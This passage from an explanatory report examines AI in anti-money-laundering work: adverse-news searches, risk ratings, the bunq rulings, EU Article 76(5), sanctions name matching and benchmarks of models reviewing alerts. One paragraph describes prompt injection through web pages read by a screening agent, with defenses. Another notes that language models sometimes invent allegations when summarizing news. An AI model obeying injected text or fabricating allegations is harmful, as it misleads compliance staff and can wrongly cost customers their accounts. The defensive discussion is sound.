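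Banks would not have to ask everyone about immigration status, and Crowell & Moring note that the proposal does not define the risk indicators or supervisory concerns that would justify asking. According to Biometric Update's *Treasury proposes immigration status checks in financial identity verification*, FinCEN suggests that a foreign identity document from an owner who lives in the United States could be one reason. A system that automatically asked every such owner would question people largely because of their nationality. Crowell & Moring warn of discrimination claims, and WilmerHale expect that Congress, the states or a later administration may examine banks' reasons for asking. A named person should therefore decide when to ask and record the reason at the time.

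### Searching for adverse news

Adverse news means public reports that link a customer to crime or misconduct. An agent can search in many languages, group articles about the same event and summarize them, which would take a person hours. Its most common difficulty is telling apart people who share a name.

Suppose the agent finds that a Marcus Webb faced fraud charges in Florida in 2014. It may attach the charge to Northfield's part-owner of the same name, who was a student in Oregon at the time. Even a small rate of such mix-ups produces mostly false findings, because few customers have a criminal past. In an invented example, 100 of a firm's 100,000 customers have adverse news. A search that finds 95 percent of the real cases and wrongly links 2 percent of the other customers to somebody else's crime will produce 95 correct findings and 1,998 wrong ones. If the firm closed accounts automatically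 on this basis, it would wrongly close about 21 accounts for every correct closure. A reviewer should therefore look for a second match, such as age, address or occupation, before accepting a finding. Name matches against sanctions lists raise the same problem, with stricter legal consequences.

Even an article about the right person may be out of date. Newspapers often report charges more prominently than acquittals, so an agent that summarizes what it finds may present a dropped case as a live one. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, will require firms that use data on crimes to have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A reviewer can make these distinctions by looking up how the case ended, and so can an agent if the firm tells it to search for the outcome and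 to report when it finds none.

When summarizing articles, language models sometimes invent an allegation or combine two articles into one. A firm can require a saved copy of the source for every statement, and software can check that the copy exists and contains the customer's name. This check does not establish whether the article supports the summary, so the reviewer should read the original for any finding that could lead to a refusal.

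A web page can also contain text that a model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Guda and colleagues reduced this risk by using software to extract only the fields needed for the check and remove personal details before passing the data to the model. Malicious text in one of those fields could still reach the model. They argue that an audit could detect manipulation only when the resulting decision departed from the lender's policy.

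The same defense cannot fully apply to a news search, because the free text is the evidence. It is safer to let the searching agent report findings but not change a rating or approve a customer. Reviewers also need to sample the searches that found nothing, since a person with something to hide would want that result.

### Rating risk

Nie and colleagues describe older systems in which a customer's risk rating could stay the same for years unless someone changed it by hand. Newer systems recalculate the rating as transactions arrive and compare each customer with a group of similar customers.

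They also warn that a model can learn to penalize people from certain places or occupations too heavily. If past reviewers escalated every customer with ties to Vietnam, a model trained on their decisions might rate Northfield high for that reason alone. The closer monitoring would then produce more alerts, which would seem to confirm the rating. A reviewer can break this loop by recognizing that payments to Vietnam are normal for a company that imports Vietnamese furniture. But reviewing single cases won't reveal a pattern across thousands of customers, so the firm also has to compare ratings and error rates between groups.

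When ratings update continuously, having a person approve every change takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a bank has a million customers and one in a thousand moves between risk levels each day. At ten minutes per change, the reviews would take 167 hours a day, the work of about 21 people. The bank could let the underlying score move freely and ask for approval only when a change has lasted two weeks and would alter the checks the customer gets. Waiting is fairly safe before lowering a rating, but waiting to raise one gives a criminal two more weeks of light monitoring.

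### bunq and the Dutch central bank

Firms must also understand what an account is for. The Dutch app-based bank bunq predicted this instead of asking the customer. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* describes the "regular user profile" bunq gave each new retail customer, for example someone aged 18 to 60 who makes up to 150 payments a month and holds at most €10,000. bunq had built the profile with data analysis and AI and considered these customers low-risk. It kept checking whether customers still fitted the profile and asked questions only when they did not, according to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*.

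The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), ordered bunq in 2019 to change its approach. DNB argued that bunq learned nothing specific about an individual customer from an assumption about customers in general, so it was establishing the purpose of the account later, through transaction monitoring. It also argued that a bank that gives everyone the same profile cannot recognize what is unusual for a particular customer.

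On October 18, 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, rejected both arguments. Dutch law required bunq to determine the purpose of the account but did not prescribe a method, and a reasoned assumption could be enough to assess the risk. For existing business customers, bunq could update its files from information it already had. But the tribunal also found that bunq had failed to investigate where some customers' money came from and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, people in prominent public positions who carry a higher risk of corruption. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) also lists a failure to identify beneficial owners.

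The case established that a Dutch bank did not have to ask the customer every question. Supporters of automation often read it as approval of AI in due diligence, but the dispute was about what the law required, and the ruling is no evidence that the profile separated launderers from ordinary customers well.

bunq's later trouble came from the customers who needed individual attention. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) concerns the period from January 2021 to May 2022, when the bank did not adequately follow up warning signs in four high-risk files. In the files DNB examined, bunq could not explain why it had reported some transactions but not similar ones. DNB fined it €2.6 million, and bunq appealed in November 2025. A standard profile saves work on ordinary customers, but the bank still needs enough skilled people for the rest.

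The new EU regulation may also make it harder for firms to rely on assumptions about customers. According to Mondaq's *Customer Due Diligence Measures*, the information firms will have to collect includes the economic rationale of a transaction, the source and destination of funds, and the customer's occupation. Firms can't reliably infer an occupation from a profile, even if the profile can predict how many payments the customer will make.

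### Periodic review

At a periodic review, the firm checks whether the customer's file is still correct. An agent can compare the file with company registers, news and recent transactions, then fill in the review form. One danger is circular confirmation. The agent may report that Northfield still imports furniture because a commercial database lists it as a furniture importer, when that description was copied from an old filing. A person can call Cole and ask what the company sells now.

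AMLA's draft guidelines of June 2026 combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events such as a change of owner, unusual transactions or adverse news. Mondaq's *AMLA Publishes Draft Guidelines On Ongoing Monitoring Under Article 26(5) AMLR* reports that firms could review low-risk customers less intensively if nothing new has happened, and would not automatically have to collect a new document whenever one expires. Software is well suited to event-triggered reviews because it can monitor every customer at little cost. However, if it misses an event, the customer's file may stay wrong until the next scheduled review, so the firm should fully review a random sample of customers for whom the software detected no change.

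### Automated decisions under Article 76(5)

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) is the formal name of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation. It applies from July 10, 2027, except for a part that follows in July 2029. Article 76(5) allows firms to adopt decisions that result from automated processes, including profiling and AI systems, on three conditions:

- The system may process only data that the firm obtained under Chapter III, the chapter on customer due diligence.
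- Any decision on taking or keeping a customer, on a one-off transaction or on the level of due diligence needs "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision".
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report.

The limit on data would stop a bank from adding, for example, a marketing profile to its risk model. The same article also prohibits using due diligence data for commercial purposes.

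The requirement for human intervention covers acceptances as well as refusals, so a European lender could not simply copy the American system, which settled about four in five cases without a reviewer. Article 76 does not define "meaningful". Its references to "any decision" and to the accuracy of "such a decision" fit better with a person considering each decision than with people only setting the criteria, handling the exceptions and checking a sample, though a bank might argue that this is sufficient.

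An earlier judgment suggests that a reviewer's signature alone will not be enough. *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)* concerned credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender draws strongly on it. The case arose under a different law, and Article 76(5) does not apply yet, but the reasoning is relevant when a reviewer accepts every rating the system proposes, because the system then makes the decision in practice. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for some systems.

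To meet the right to an explanation, firms should build these systems to give reasons a customer can challenge, such as "we could not confirm who owns Harbor" rather than "your score was 71". Yet Article 73 of the European Union regulation forbids firms from telling a customer that the firm is assessing them for suspicious activity or has reported them. An AI system that writes to customers should therefore have no access to suspicion records, and a person who knows both the reason for a refusal and the prohibition should check any letter about it.

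### Refusing and closing accounts

Under the EU regulation, a firm that cannot complete due diligence must not start the relationship, must end an existing one, and must consider filing a report. AMLA's draft guidelines would allow the firm to restrict an account before ending the relationship, while it waits for the missing information, as long as it controls the risk. That would make an AI system's mistake much easier to correct, because an innocent customer could still supply the missing information and regain full use of the account.

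Many wrongful refusals happen before anyone has made a decision. In the American lending system, about one in nine legitimate applicants could not start an application because the lender required both a working mobile number and a working email address. Most of them had lost access to an old email account or forgotten which one they had used. The lender considered a separate route for them but decided it was too expensive for the product. Out of 100 applicants, about 11 dropped out at the start, 71 went straight through and 18 reached a person. Having a person approve every rejection would not have helped the 11, because there was no case to review. A firm can find such people only by counting who abandons the application at each step.

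When banks share information about customers, one bank's mistake can spread to others. The EU regulation lets groups of firms share information about customers and suspicions, but a member may not refuse or drop a customer based on shared information without assessing it. If the information contributes to a refusal, the firm must record where it came from. An agent that treated another bank's warning as its own finding would break the regulation, and the customer could lose several accounts because of one error.

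Closing an account over financial crime risk can be lawful even if the customer objects. Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, ruled in March that bunq could close a customer's account because of crypto investments and signs of improper use. Banks can end a customer relationship without proof of a crime, as long as they can explain their reasons to a complaints body.

In the United States, political pressure is mostly against closing accounts. "Debanking" commonly means refusing or closing accounts for reasons that critics consider unrelated to financial risk. SDBA's *November 2025 Regulatory Report* (2025) describes an October 2025 federal proposal aimed at decisions based on a customer's political, social, cultural or religious views, or on lawful business that is politically out of favor and might harm a bank's reputation. PRIA's *New Rules Proposed to Fight Money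 Laundering Better* says that FinCEN's April 2026 proposal on compliance programs is also meant to discourage blanket refusals. FinCEN wants closures to be based on legitimate money laundering risks and relevant facts about the customer.

An AI system can work against this policy even if it has no rule about politics or religion. If a bank used to close most accounts of gun dealers or crypto firms, a model trained on those closures will recommend more of them, perhaps by relying on the type of payments such firms receive. The reviewer needs to see the facts behind the recommendation and ask whether they would justify closing any other customer's account.

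The November ownership proposal, by contrast, encourages banks to examine some customers' immigration status more closely. A bank could face criticism both for closing an account on weak evidence and for failing to investigate the same customer. It can best protect itself against both criticisms by recording the specific facts behind each decision.

Customers have a right to learn those facts only in some cases. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles Americans to accurate reasons when a lender refuses them credit, and Guda and colleagues note that this requirement remained in force after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on AI lending in May 2025. But the Act covers only credit, so it would not require a money transmitter that turned Northfield away to tell Cole why.

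## Sanctions screening: which name matches a machine may dismiss

When the transmitter examines Northfield Furnishings for money laundering, the legal test is what it knew, suspected or had reason to suspect. Sanctions law is stricter. If one of Northfield's payments reaches a sanctioned person, the transmitter can be liable even if none of its staff had reason to know.

### Liability without knowledge

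The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose civil penalties under strict liability, which means it does not have to prove fault. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) puts the maximum at $377,700 for each violation of the main sanctions statute, at January 2025 rates. Good screening does not excuse a breach, but it can reduce the penalty, because OFAC may treat a sound compliance program as a mitigating factor. OFAC may also halve the base penalty for a firm that reports its own violation.

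OFAC requires firms to obey sanctions but does not require them to use screening software. In practice, a firm with more than a few customers cannot comply without it.

If the software finds a true match, the firm has to work out what to do with the payment. It blocks the payment if a blocked person has an interest in it, which means freezing the money in a separate interest-bearing account. It rejects the payment if sanctions prohibit the transaction but no blocked person is involved, as with some payments to North Korea. It may process the payment if the transaction is exempt or OFAC has licensed it.

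The firm must report a block or a rejection to OFAC within 10 business days. If the transmitter blocked a payment on March 12, its report would be due on March 26, sixteen days before the suspicious activity report on the same customer. The transmitter would also have to keep the records for ten years instead of five.

### From a list update to an alert

Firms screen names against a sanctions list that changes often. National Law Review's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026) records new American designations on at least five days that month. A firm that loaded the list only on Mondays would have missed Bitbank, an Iranian crypto platform that OFAC added on Thursday, September 17, for four days. Updates also remove names and correct details. According to Willkie's *OFAC removes 84 parties from sanctions list as part of modernization initiative* (2026), OFAC updated the identifying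 information in July for some of the people and companies that stayed on the list.

The software then normalizes names so that trivial differences do not matter, converting everything to lower case, stripping punctuation and expanding abbreviations such as "Ltd". Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, point out that a rule turning "St." into "street" will get "St. Mary's Lane" wrong. They add that normalization is less reliable for names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common original languages on OFAC's lists.

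Next comes fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are. One common method counts the edits (letters added, removed or replaced) that turn one name into the other. The score is then

100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer name).

Suppose the sanctions list includes Yevgeny Khodakov, an invented man whose Russian name can be written in Latin letters in several ways. The table shows how four names that might appear on a payment score against his. In each comparison, the longer name has 16 characters, including the space.

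| Name on the payment | Is this the listed man? | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yevgeni Khodakov | Yes | 1 | 94 |
| Yevgeny Khodanov | No | 1 | 94 |
| Yevgeny Kazakov | No | 3 | 81 |
| Evgenii Hodakov | Yes | 4 | 75 |

The firm chooses a threshold, and the software raises an alert for any score at or above it. No threshold separates the listed man from the two strangers. At 90, the software flags one spelling of the listed man's name and one stranger, but misses another spelling, Evgenii Hodakov. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds only the second stranger. At 75, the software catches Hodakov but also flags many other Yevgenys.

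Phonetic matching is of limited help here. Soundex, one of the algorithms that OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* uses, keeps the first letter of a name, so it codes Khodakov as K321 and Hodakov as H321. A better remedy is a rule for Russian names that treats "kh" as "h", "ye" as "e", and "y" or "ii" as "i". Both spellings then become "evgeni hodakov" and score 100. But applying this rule to every name would turn Khan into Han and create new false positives.

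OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a threshold and tells users to set their own according to their risks. The slider on its free search tool starts at 100, which OFAC describes as an exact match. Small firms that rely on the tool and leave the slider there will miss even close spelling variants such as "Yevgeni".

### Comparing the rest of the record

A name match is only a reason to look further. OFAC's advice, updated on September 9, 2026, recommends comparing everything in the list entry with everything the firm knows, including birth date and place, nationality, identification numbers, addresses and former names. An address alone may not be enough, because many companies can register at the same one. If the firm can reasonably determine that the match is not valid, it may proceed. It should record the steps it took and the information it relied on, so an AI system that stores only "score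 12, dismissed" does not record enough.

Screening systems often have little to compare. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025), from an organization that compiles sanctions data, notes that a system may have only a name and perhaps a country of residence. If the payment to Evgenii Hodakov includes no birth date, nothing contradicts the match, but software that counts an empty field as a difference will wrongly dismiss the match. The transmitter should hold the payment and ask for more information.

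The source of the information also matters. An analyst earlier dismissed a match on a workshop director because his birth date was twenty years off. That date is good evidence if it came from a passport, but if Cole typed it into a payment form, the transmitter is relying on someone who wants the payment to go through.

Ownership needs a separate check because some blocked companies appear on no list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly. This calculation differs from the one for beneficial owners. In the earlier example, Lena Ortiz had a 27 percent stake in Northfield through Harbor and Bayside, and she owned at least half of each. If Ortiz were blocked, Harbor and Bayside would be too. Northfield would also be blocked, because Harbor and Bayside together own 50 percent of it. A system that reused the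 27 percent figure would fail to block Northfield's payments.

A firm that has dismissed a match usually doesn't want to see it again at the next payment, so it can put the person on what OFAC calls a false hit list, and the software suppresses the alert. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance*, from 2015, accepts this as a common and legitimate practice after a thorough review. It advises firms to stop suppressing the alert when OFAC adds or changes a similar entry, and to look again when a customer's address, ownership or business changes. If OFAC corrected the listed man's birth date, the reason for clearing the workshop director might no longer hold. An AI system therefore has to record which fact each dismissal depended on, so that software can reopen the case when that fact changes.

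### What language models add

Allen and Hatfield of the Federal Reserve Board tested whether language models compare names better than fuzzy matching does. They took 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025. They paired each one with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a plausible variant, and a near miss that should not match. For example, "Mellat Ins. Co." is a variant of Mellat Insurance Company, while "Mellot Insurance Corp." is a near miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped write the variants and near misses, and people reviewed them.

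Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one each from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, then scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100. The comparison below is between these models and the best conventional method, which cleaned up the text and then chose among several fuzzy algorithms. The comparison averages the results over thresholds from 80 to 95.

| | Larger language models | Smaller language models |
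|---|---|---|
| False positives | 92% fewer | 80% fewer |
| True matches detected | 11% more | 11% more |
| Average time per comparison | 0.45 seconds | 0.34 seconds |

The gains in detection and in false positives have different causes. On uncleaned text, the models found about 40 percent more matches than the average fuzzy method. That lead shrank to about 17 percent once Allen and Hatfield had standardized common abbreviations, so a firm can get much of the improvement in detection by cleaning its data. The cut in false positives hardly changed, and this seems to be the main benefit of using language models. They can distinguish between companies with similar names, which methods that only compare letters cannot do.

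The drawback of the larger models is their speed. They took three minutes to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about 0.007 seconds. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, checking one payee against 10,000 listed names would take 75 minutes.

Allen and Hatfield therefore also tried a cascade. It first counted identical strings as matches, then counted pairs with a fuzzy score above 98 as matches and those below 45 as non-matches, and sent only the rest to a language model. This cut the average time for the larger models by 45 percent, and using only the fastest of them halved it again. Accuracy barely changed, but the two cut-offs were chosen after looking at results on the same data, which makes them look better than they would on new data. Allen and Hatfield give no cost in dollars and did not count the staff time that fewer false positives would save. They recommend this kind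 of cascade for payments, while account opening leaves time to use the models more widely.

It is less clear how well the results apply to a real compliance department. Half of the test pairs were true matches, whereas real alerts are nearly all false. The organizations came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet. Most importantly, the test left out personal names because judging phonetic transliterations was beyond its scope. It therefore provides no direct evidence about cases like Yevgeny Khodakov's, the kind that worry compliance officers.

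The models' scores also clustered between 0 and 10 or between 90 and 100, so moving the threshold made little difference. If a fuzzy matcher scores Hodakov at 75, a lower threshold would still flag him, but a language model that gets him wrong may score him at 5. A firm that planned to send only mid-range scores to a person would therefore send almost no matches for review.

OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes experiments in which language models decide whether two records of sanctioned or politically exposed people refer to the same person. The models use context beyond the name, such as where the person went to school. This could help a bank that has a full customer file, but it is much less useful to a transmitter that has one line of payment data.

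### Ranking, dismissing and confirming

A firm can use the same model in three ways, and the risks are very different.

If AI only ranks the alerts, a person still reviews all of them, starting with the most likely matches. A true match ranked at the bottom waits longer, but no money moves as long as the firm holds payments until someone has reviewed the alert. This saves less time than letting the AI dismiss alerts.

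Letting AI dismiss matches saves the most time and is also the most dangerous. Suppose a firm gets 50,000 alerts a year, of which ten are true matches. A system that dismissed every alert would be right 99.98 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a useless measure. The firm needs to know how many of the ten true matches the system dismisses. Ten cases a year are too few to measure that, and a random sample of dismissed alerts will probably contain no true matches.

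An innocent customer whose money is held up will call the firm, but a sanctioned person who has been paid because a machine wrongly dismissed a match will not. The payment may leave within minutes, and under strict liability the firm is liable for it even if the dismissal looked reasonable.

A firm can get better evidence of how often its system misses true matches by planting test cases, such as listed names with altered spellings. If the system escalates all of 300 such cases, the firm can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of similar cases. The test covers only the disguises that the firm thought of.

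AI can reasonably dismiss a match when reliable facts contradict it, for instance when the list entry is a ship and the payee is a person, or when a verified birth date, nationality and passport number all differ. It should not dismiss a match because the names look different to the model, or because information is missing. Some compliance officers conclude that software should never dismiss a match, but this is hard to reconcile with what firms already do. Every threshold dismisses millions of comparisons that nobody sees, false hit lists suppress alerts by design, and OFAC lets firms leave out the aliases it classifies as weak. People working through a long queue also make mistakes.

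Confirming a match differs from dismissing one because it has legal consequences for the customer. A firm cannot simply return money it has blocked by mistake. OFAC tells people whose funds were frozen through mistaken identity to apply for a license to release them, and warns of delays when it is busy. Choosing wrongly between blocking and rejecting a payment is also serious, because a firm that rejects a payment it should have blocked may send the money back to a sanctioned person.

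The right answer can also change within days. On September 8, 2026, OFAC suspended its standing license for certain payments to Iran for flights through its airspace, but allowed firms to wind down existing business until September 23. A payment that was lawful on September 23 could be a violation the next day. An AI system can find and quote the license, but someone with authority should read it before the firm freezes anything.

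OFAC wrote in *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) that "human intervention becomes critical" when software flags innocent transactions. It also advised firms to talk to OFAC before blocking, unless they had an exact match or other information that the hit was a real target. The September 2026 guidance removes most of that support, since OFAC now states that it does not confirm matches or false positives. Neither document makes human approval a legal requirement, but they leave the firm to decide alone, which is a good reason to give the decision to a named person.

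Holding a payment is much easier to reverse than blocking it, so AI can place the hold at once, gather the documents and propose an outcome. A person can then decide whether to block, reject or release the payment.

### Starling Bank screened against 39 names

All of this assumes that the screening software raises the right alerts. At Starling, a British app-based bank, it did not. From July 2017, a faulty setting made the software compare individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK sanctions list, those who had UK citizenship or residency.

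According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the British conduct regulator, an internal review in January 2023 found that the system had raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers for seven months. Starling corrected the setting and rescreened its 3.5 million active customers, which produced about 48,000 alerts. At least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

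An ordinary configuration error caused the failure, and the notice does not attribute it to AI. Staff could not have found the error by reviewing alerts, because the other 3,049 names produced none. Starling had no formal method for testing its screening and no reports on alert volumes. The FCA had also warned the bank in March 2021 that in practice it was screening customers only against people with known links to the UK.

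The FCA fined Starling £29 million, partly for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. The bank had also screened payments with a tool designed for screening customers. When it rechecked nearly 4 million past payments, it got 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments, and the work took sixteen months. Banks want AI to dismiss matches because of workloads like this.

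American cases have also centered on screening software, though the clearest are older. The legal commentary *OFAC Lists FAQ 892* discusses OFAC's 2021 settlement with the money transmitter MoneyGram, which had failed to screen transactions related to federal inmates. Problems continued after MoneyGram began screening them, and OFAC pointed to failures in MoneyGram's fuzzy logic.

Running every name on the list through the live system and counting the alerts would have exposed Starling's fault. Starling would have seen 39 alerts instead of the 3,088 it expected. A firm should repeat this simple test after every change to the list or the software, first with the original spellings and then with altered ones. If AI dismisses matches before staff see them, the firm also has to count the alerts that reach the AI. Otherwise staff can't tell whether their queue is short because the AI is working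 well or because the screening has broken.

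## Transaction monitoring: closing alerts without a person

Alerts about possible money laundering seldom have a right answer, unlike sanctions matches, where the payee either is the listed person or is not. But reviewers have more time to decide on them. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026), which proposes a detection system for banks, calls real-time detection "kind of a non-requirement" because filing deadlines are fairly relaxed. It also warns that banks are more likely to be fined if they automate aggressively and nobody validates the alerts.

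### What a first-line reviewer does

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, list what reviewers draw on: the rule or score that raised the alert, the transactions around it, the customer's file, the firm's policies and descriptions of known laundering patterns, and earlier cases. For Northfield's March alert, the review might go like this:

1. Read why the alert fired. Northfield's fourteen transfers broke a rule on repeated small payments.
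2. Compare the activity with the account's history. Northfield normally makes larger, less frequent payments to the same three workshops.
3. Check the customer file. An importer has reason to pay suppliers abroad, but the file mentions no business in this country.
4. Look at the recipients. All nine are private individuals whom Northfield has never paid before.
5. Look for an innocent explanation. The payments could be wages for temporary workers, but nothing in the file supports that.
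6. Close or escalate the alert, and write down why.

Some firms allow a third outcome, leaving the alert open and watching the account for a few weeks. The written reason for any outcome matters because an auditor who later selects a closed alert has little else to judge the decision by.

The first four steps take up much of a person's time, but an AI agent can do them in seconds. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) illustrates the workload with a hypothetical 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift. At that rate, an analyst would handle 18 alerts a day, and a firm with 10,000 alerts a month would need about 28 analysts.

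### Ranking, recommending and closing

Ranking works as it does for sanctions matches, with people reviewing the most suspicious alerts first. *TRACK* (2026), which presents a model for ranking accounts and transactions, recommends this use and says that a high rank is not proof of wrongdoing. Ranking is safe as long as staff review every alert. If they run out of time, the firm has in effect closed the remaining alerts without recording a reason.

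If the AI recommends an outcome, a person accepts or rejects it. The value of this review depends on how many recommendations each person gets. A reviewer who gets 400 in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

When an alert is closed automatically, no person sees it unless it turns up in a sample or something later brings it back. Automatic closures also affect later reviews, because reviewers treat earlier closures as a sign that an account is harmless. If an AI system wrongly closed alerts on Northfield in January and February, it may find two reassuring entries in the file when it reviews the March alert. A firm can prevent this by labeling closures that no person has checked and by telling the system to recheck the earlier transactions instead of relying on the earlier conclusion.

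### Ten thousand alerts

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A firm gets 10,000 alerts, of which 400 are reportable. Its AI system escalates 95 percent of the reportable alerts and correctly closes 70 percent of the others.

| | Reportable | Not reportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalates | 380 | 2,880 | 3,260 |
| AI closes | 20 | 6,720 | 6,740 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

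The useful figure is the share of reportable alerts that the system closes, which is 20 out of 400, or 5 percent. The firm could also truthfully say that 99.7 percent of the closures are correct, but this means little because, as with sanctions matches, so few alerts are reportable.

Reviewing the 3,260 escalated alerts at 20 minutes each takes about nine analysts, instead of the 28 needed for all 10,000. The escalated alerts are also more worth reviewing, because nearly 12 percent of them are reportable.

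Whether 20 missed cases is too many depends partly on how many a person would have caught. At the invented prices used earlier, $100 for a review and $50,000 for a missed case, the closures save $674,000 and cost $1 million if people would have caught all 20. If people would have caught only 14, the cost of the closures falls to $700,000, close to the savings. So before a firm lets AI close alerts, it should find out how often its own reviewers miss cases, for instance by giving them and the system the same old alerts with known outcomes.

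### What a sample of closed alerts can reveal

The firm in the example doesn't know that there are 20 wrong closures. It will probably look for them by having a quality reviewer check a random sample of closed alerts. If *N* alerts were closed, *k* of them wrongly, and the reviewer checks *n*, the chance that the sample contains no wrong closure is approximately

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*.

If 20 of the 6,740 alerts were closed wrongly, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of them is (1 − 0.0445)^20, or about 40 percent. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the reviewer has to check roughly 940 alerts, or 14 percent of the total.

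Few firms check that many. *AI-native managed services for AML*, a sales page from Bretton AI, which reviews alerts for banks, says outsourcing firms typically sample 5 to 15 percent of cases. In this example, a 5 percent sample would miss every wrong closure 36 percent of the time, and a 15 percent sample would do so 4 percent of the time.

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. If the reviewer finds no error in 300 closed alerts, the firm can be 95 percent confident only that it has wrongly closed fewer than about 66 alerts, and 66 would be one in six of its reportable cases. The formula also holds only if the reviewer recognizes every wrong closure. If they recognize only 70 percent, they will find nothing in a sample of 300 more than half the time.

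Choosing the sample better often costs less than checking more alerts at random. If half of the 20 wrong closures are among the 674 closed alerts that the system scored as most suspicious, and the reviewer takes the whole sample of 300 from that group, the chance of including at least one error is over 99 percent. The firm still needs a smaller random sample of the other closed alerts.

The firm can also test the system on 300 old alerts that led to a SAR, with the outcomes removed. The system must not have been trained on these alerts. A system that misses 5 percent of reportable cases will close about 15 of them, and one that misses 10 percent will close about 30, so the firm can tell the two apart. This would be harder with a random sample of 300 closures, which would contain about one error in the first case and two in the second. However, the test covers only crimes that the firm recognized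 at the time.

Bretton AI says it checks every case. Its *AI-native financial crime operations* calls the method "agent-as-a-judge", in which one AI system grades the work of another. The second system can catch a missing document or a wrong total at little cost. But if both systems accept the same false explanation, the second will approve the first one's mistake, so people still need to check a sample of the work it approves.

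### L1 AML Bench

The 95 percent in the example was an assumption. In December 2026, Bretton AI released L1 AML Bench, a test of how well current models do first-line review. Randall (2026) reports in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* that 14 leading models worked on 79 alert investigations. A model passed a case only if it made the correct escalation decision and produced an accurate record the firm could defend.

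| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Pass rate of the best model, Gemini 4 Argon | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% |
| Decisions that matched the human analysts', all models | 65% |
| Attempts that also met the standards for reasoning and documentation | 28% |
| Average pass rate on cases with ten or more counterparties | 13% |

In 24 of the 79 cases, all 14 models failed. The order of the top models means little because, with so few cases, a difference of three percentage points is only about two cases.

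The 65 percent agreement rate is low, since a coin toss between closing and escalating would match the analysts half the time. Even when the models made the right decision, more than half of their records were inadequate. This matters less if an investigator will redo the work, but an automatically closed alert has no other record.

The models mostly had the facts they needed. For 11 of the 14, errors of judgment caused at least 70 percent of the wrong decisions. The models could identify the warning signs and still reach the wrong conclusion, so more data would not solve most of the problem.

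Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity. A firm that uses such a model to recommend outcomes can correct for this by having people closely review the proposed closures. If the model closes alerts by itself, these errors become missed cases.

Given the result for complex cases, a firm could count the counterparties in each alert before any AI reads it and send alerts with ten or more to a person. Northfield has twelve counterparties (the nine new recipients and the three workshops), so its alert would fall in the group where models passed 13 percent of cases.

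These results warrant caution. Bretton AI sells alert reviews done by its own agents and investigators, and it benefits if banks conclude that a general-purpose model is not enough. In February, Bretton AI (2026) had told customers that AI workflows "excel at" high-volume, repetitive first-line reviews. That claim and these results can both be true if the company's own software adds a lot to the underlying model, but the results Randall reports include no score for that software.

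The benchmark also treats the human analysts' decisions as correct. If an analyst wrongly closed a case, a model that escalated it was marked wrong. The test therefore cannot show that a model is better than the analysts. Some of the 35 percent disagreement may also come from cases on which two experienced people would differ.

The top five do not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bretton AI probably did not test them, since both were only weeks old. If it did, they scored no higher than 33 percent. Models have improved quickly, so a firm should treat 43 percent as a result for the autumn of 2026 and repeat the test with its own alerts.

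An earlier benchmark found similar weaknesses in a related task. Cove Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, tested models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. The best models got one in three risk ratings wrong (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*). According to Fintech Brainfood's *The Benchmark Will Eat Finance*, the industry standard for using automation in fraud work requires more than 90 percent of risk ratings to be correct.

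### Evidence in favor of AI

Banks are using AI in monitoring despite these scores. Over 20 percent of banks in a Chartis Research survey said AI was fully operational in their transaction monitoring. Much of this AI is statistical scoring, which has a better record than language models that review alerts on their own.

The best documented example is a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by staff at the Singapore bank OCBC, describes how it works. A statistical model calculates the probability that a customer is a mule from 280 features, such as how quickly money leaves the account after arriving. A second program identifies the ten features that contributed most to that probability, and a language model turns these into a short explanation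 for the analyst.

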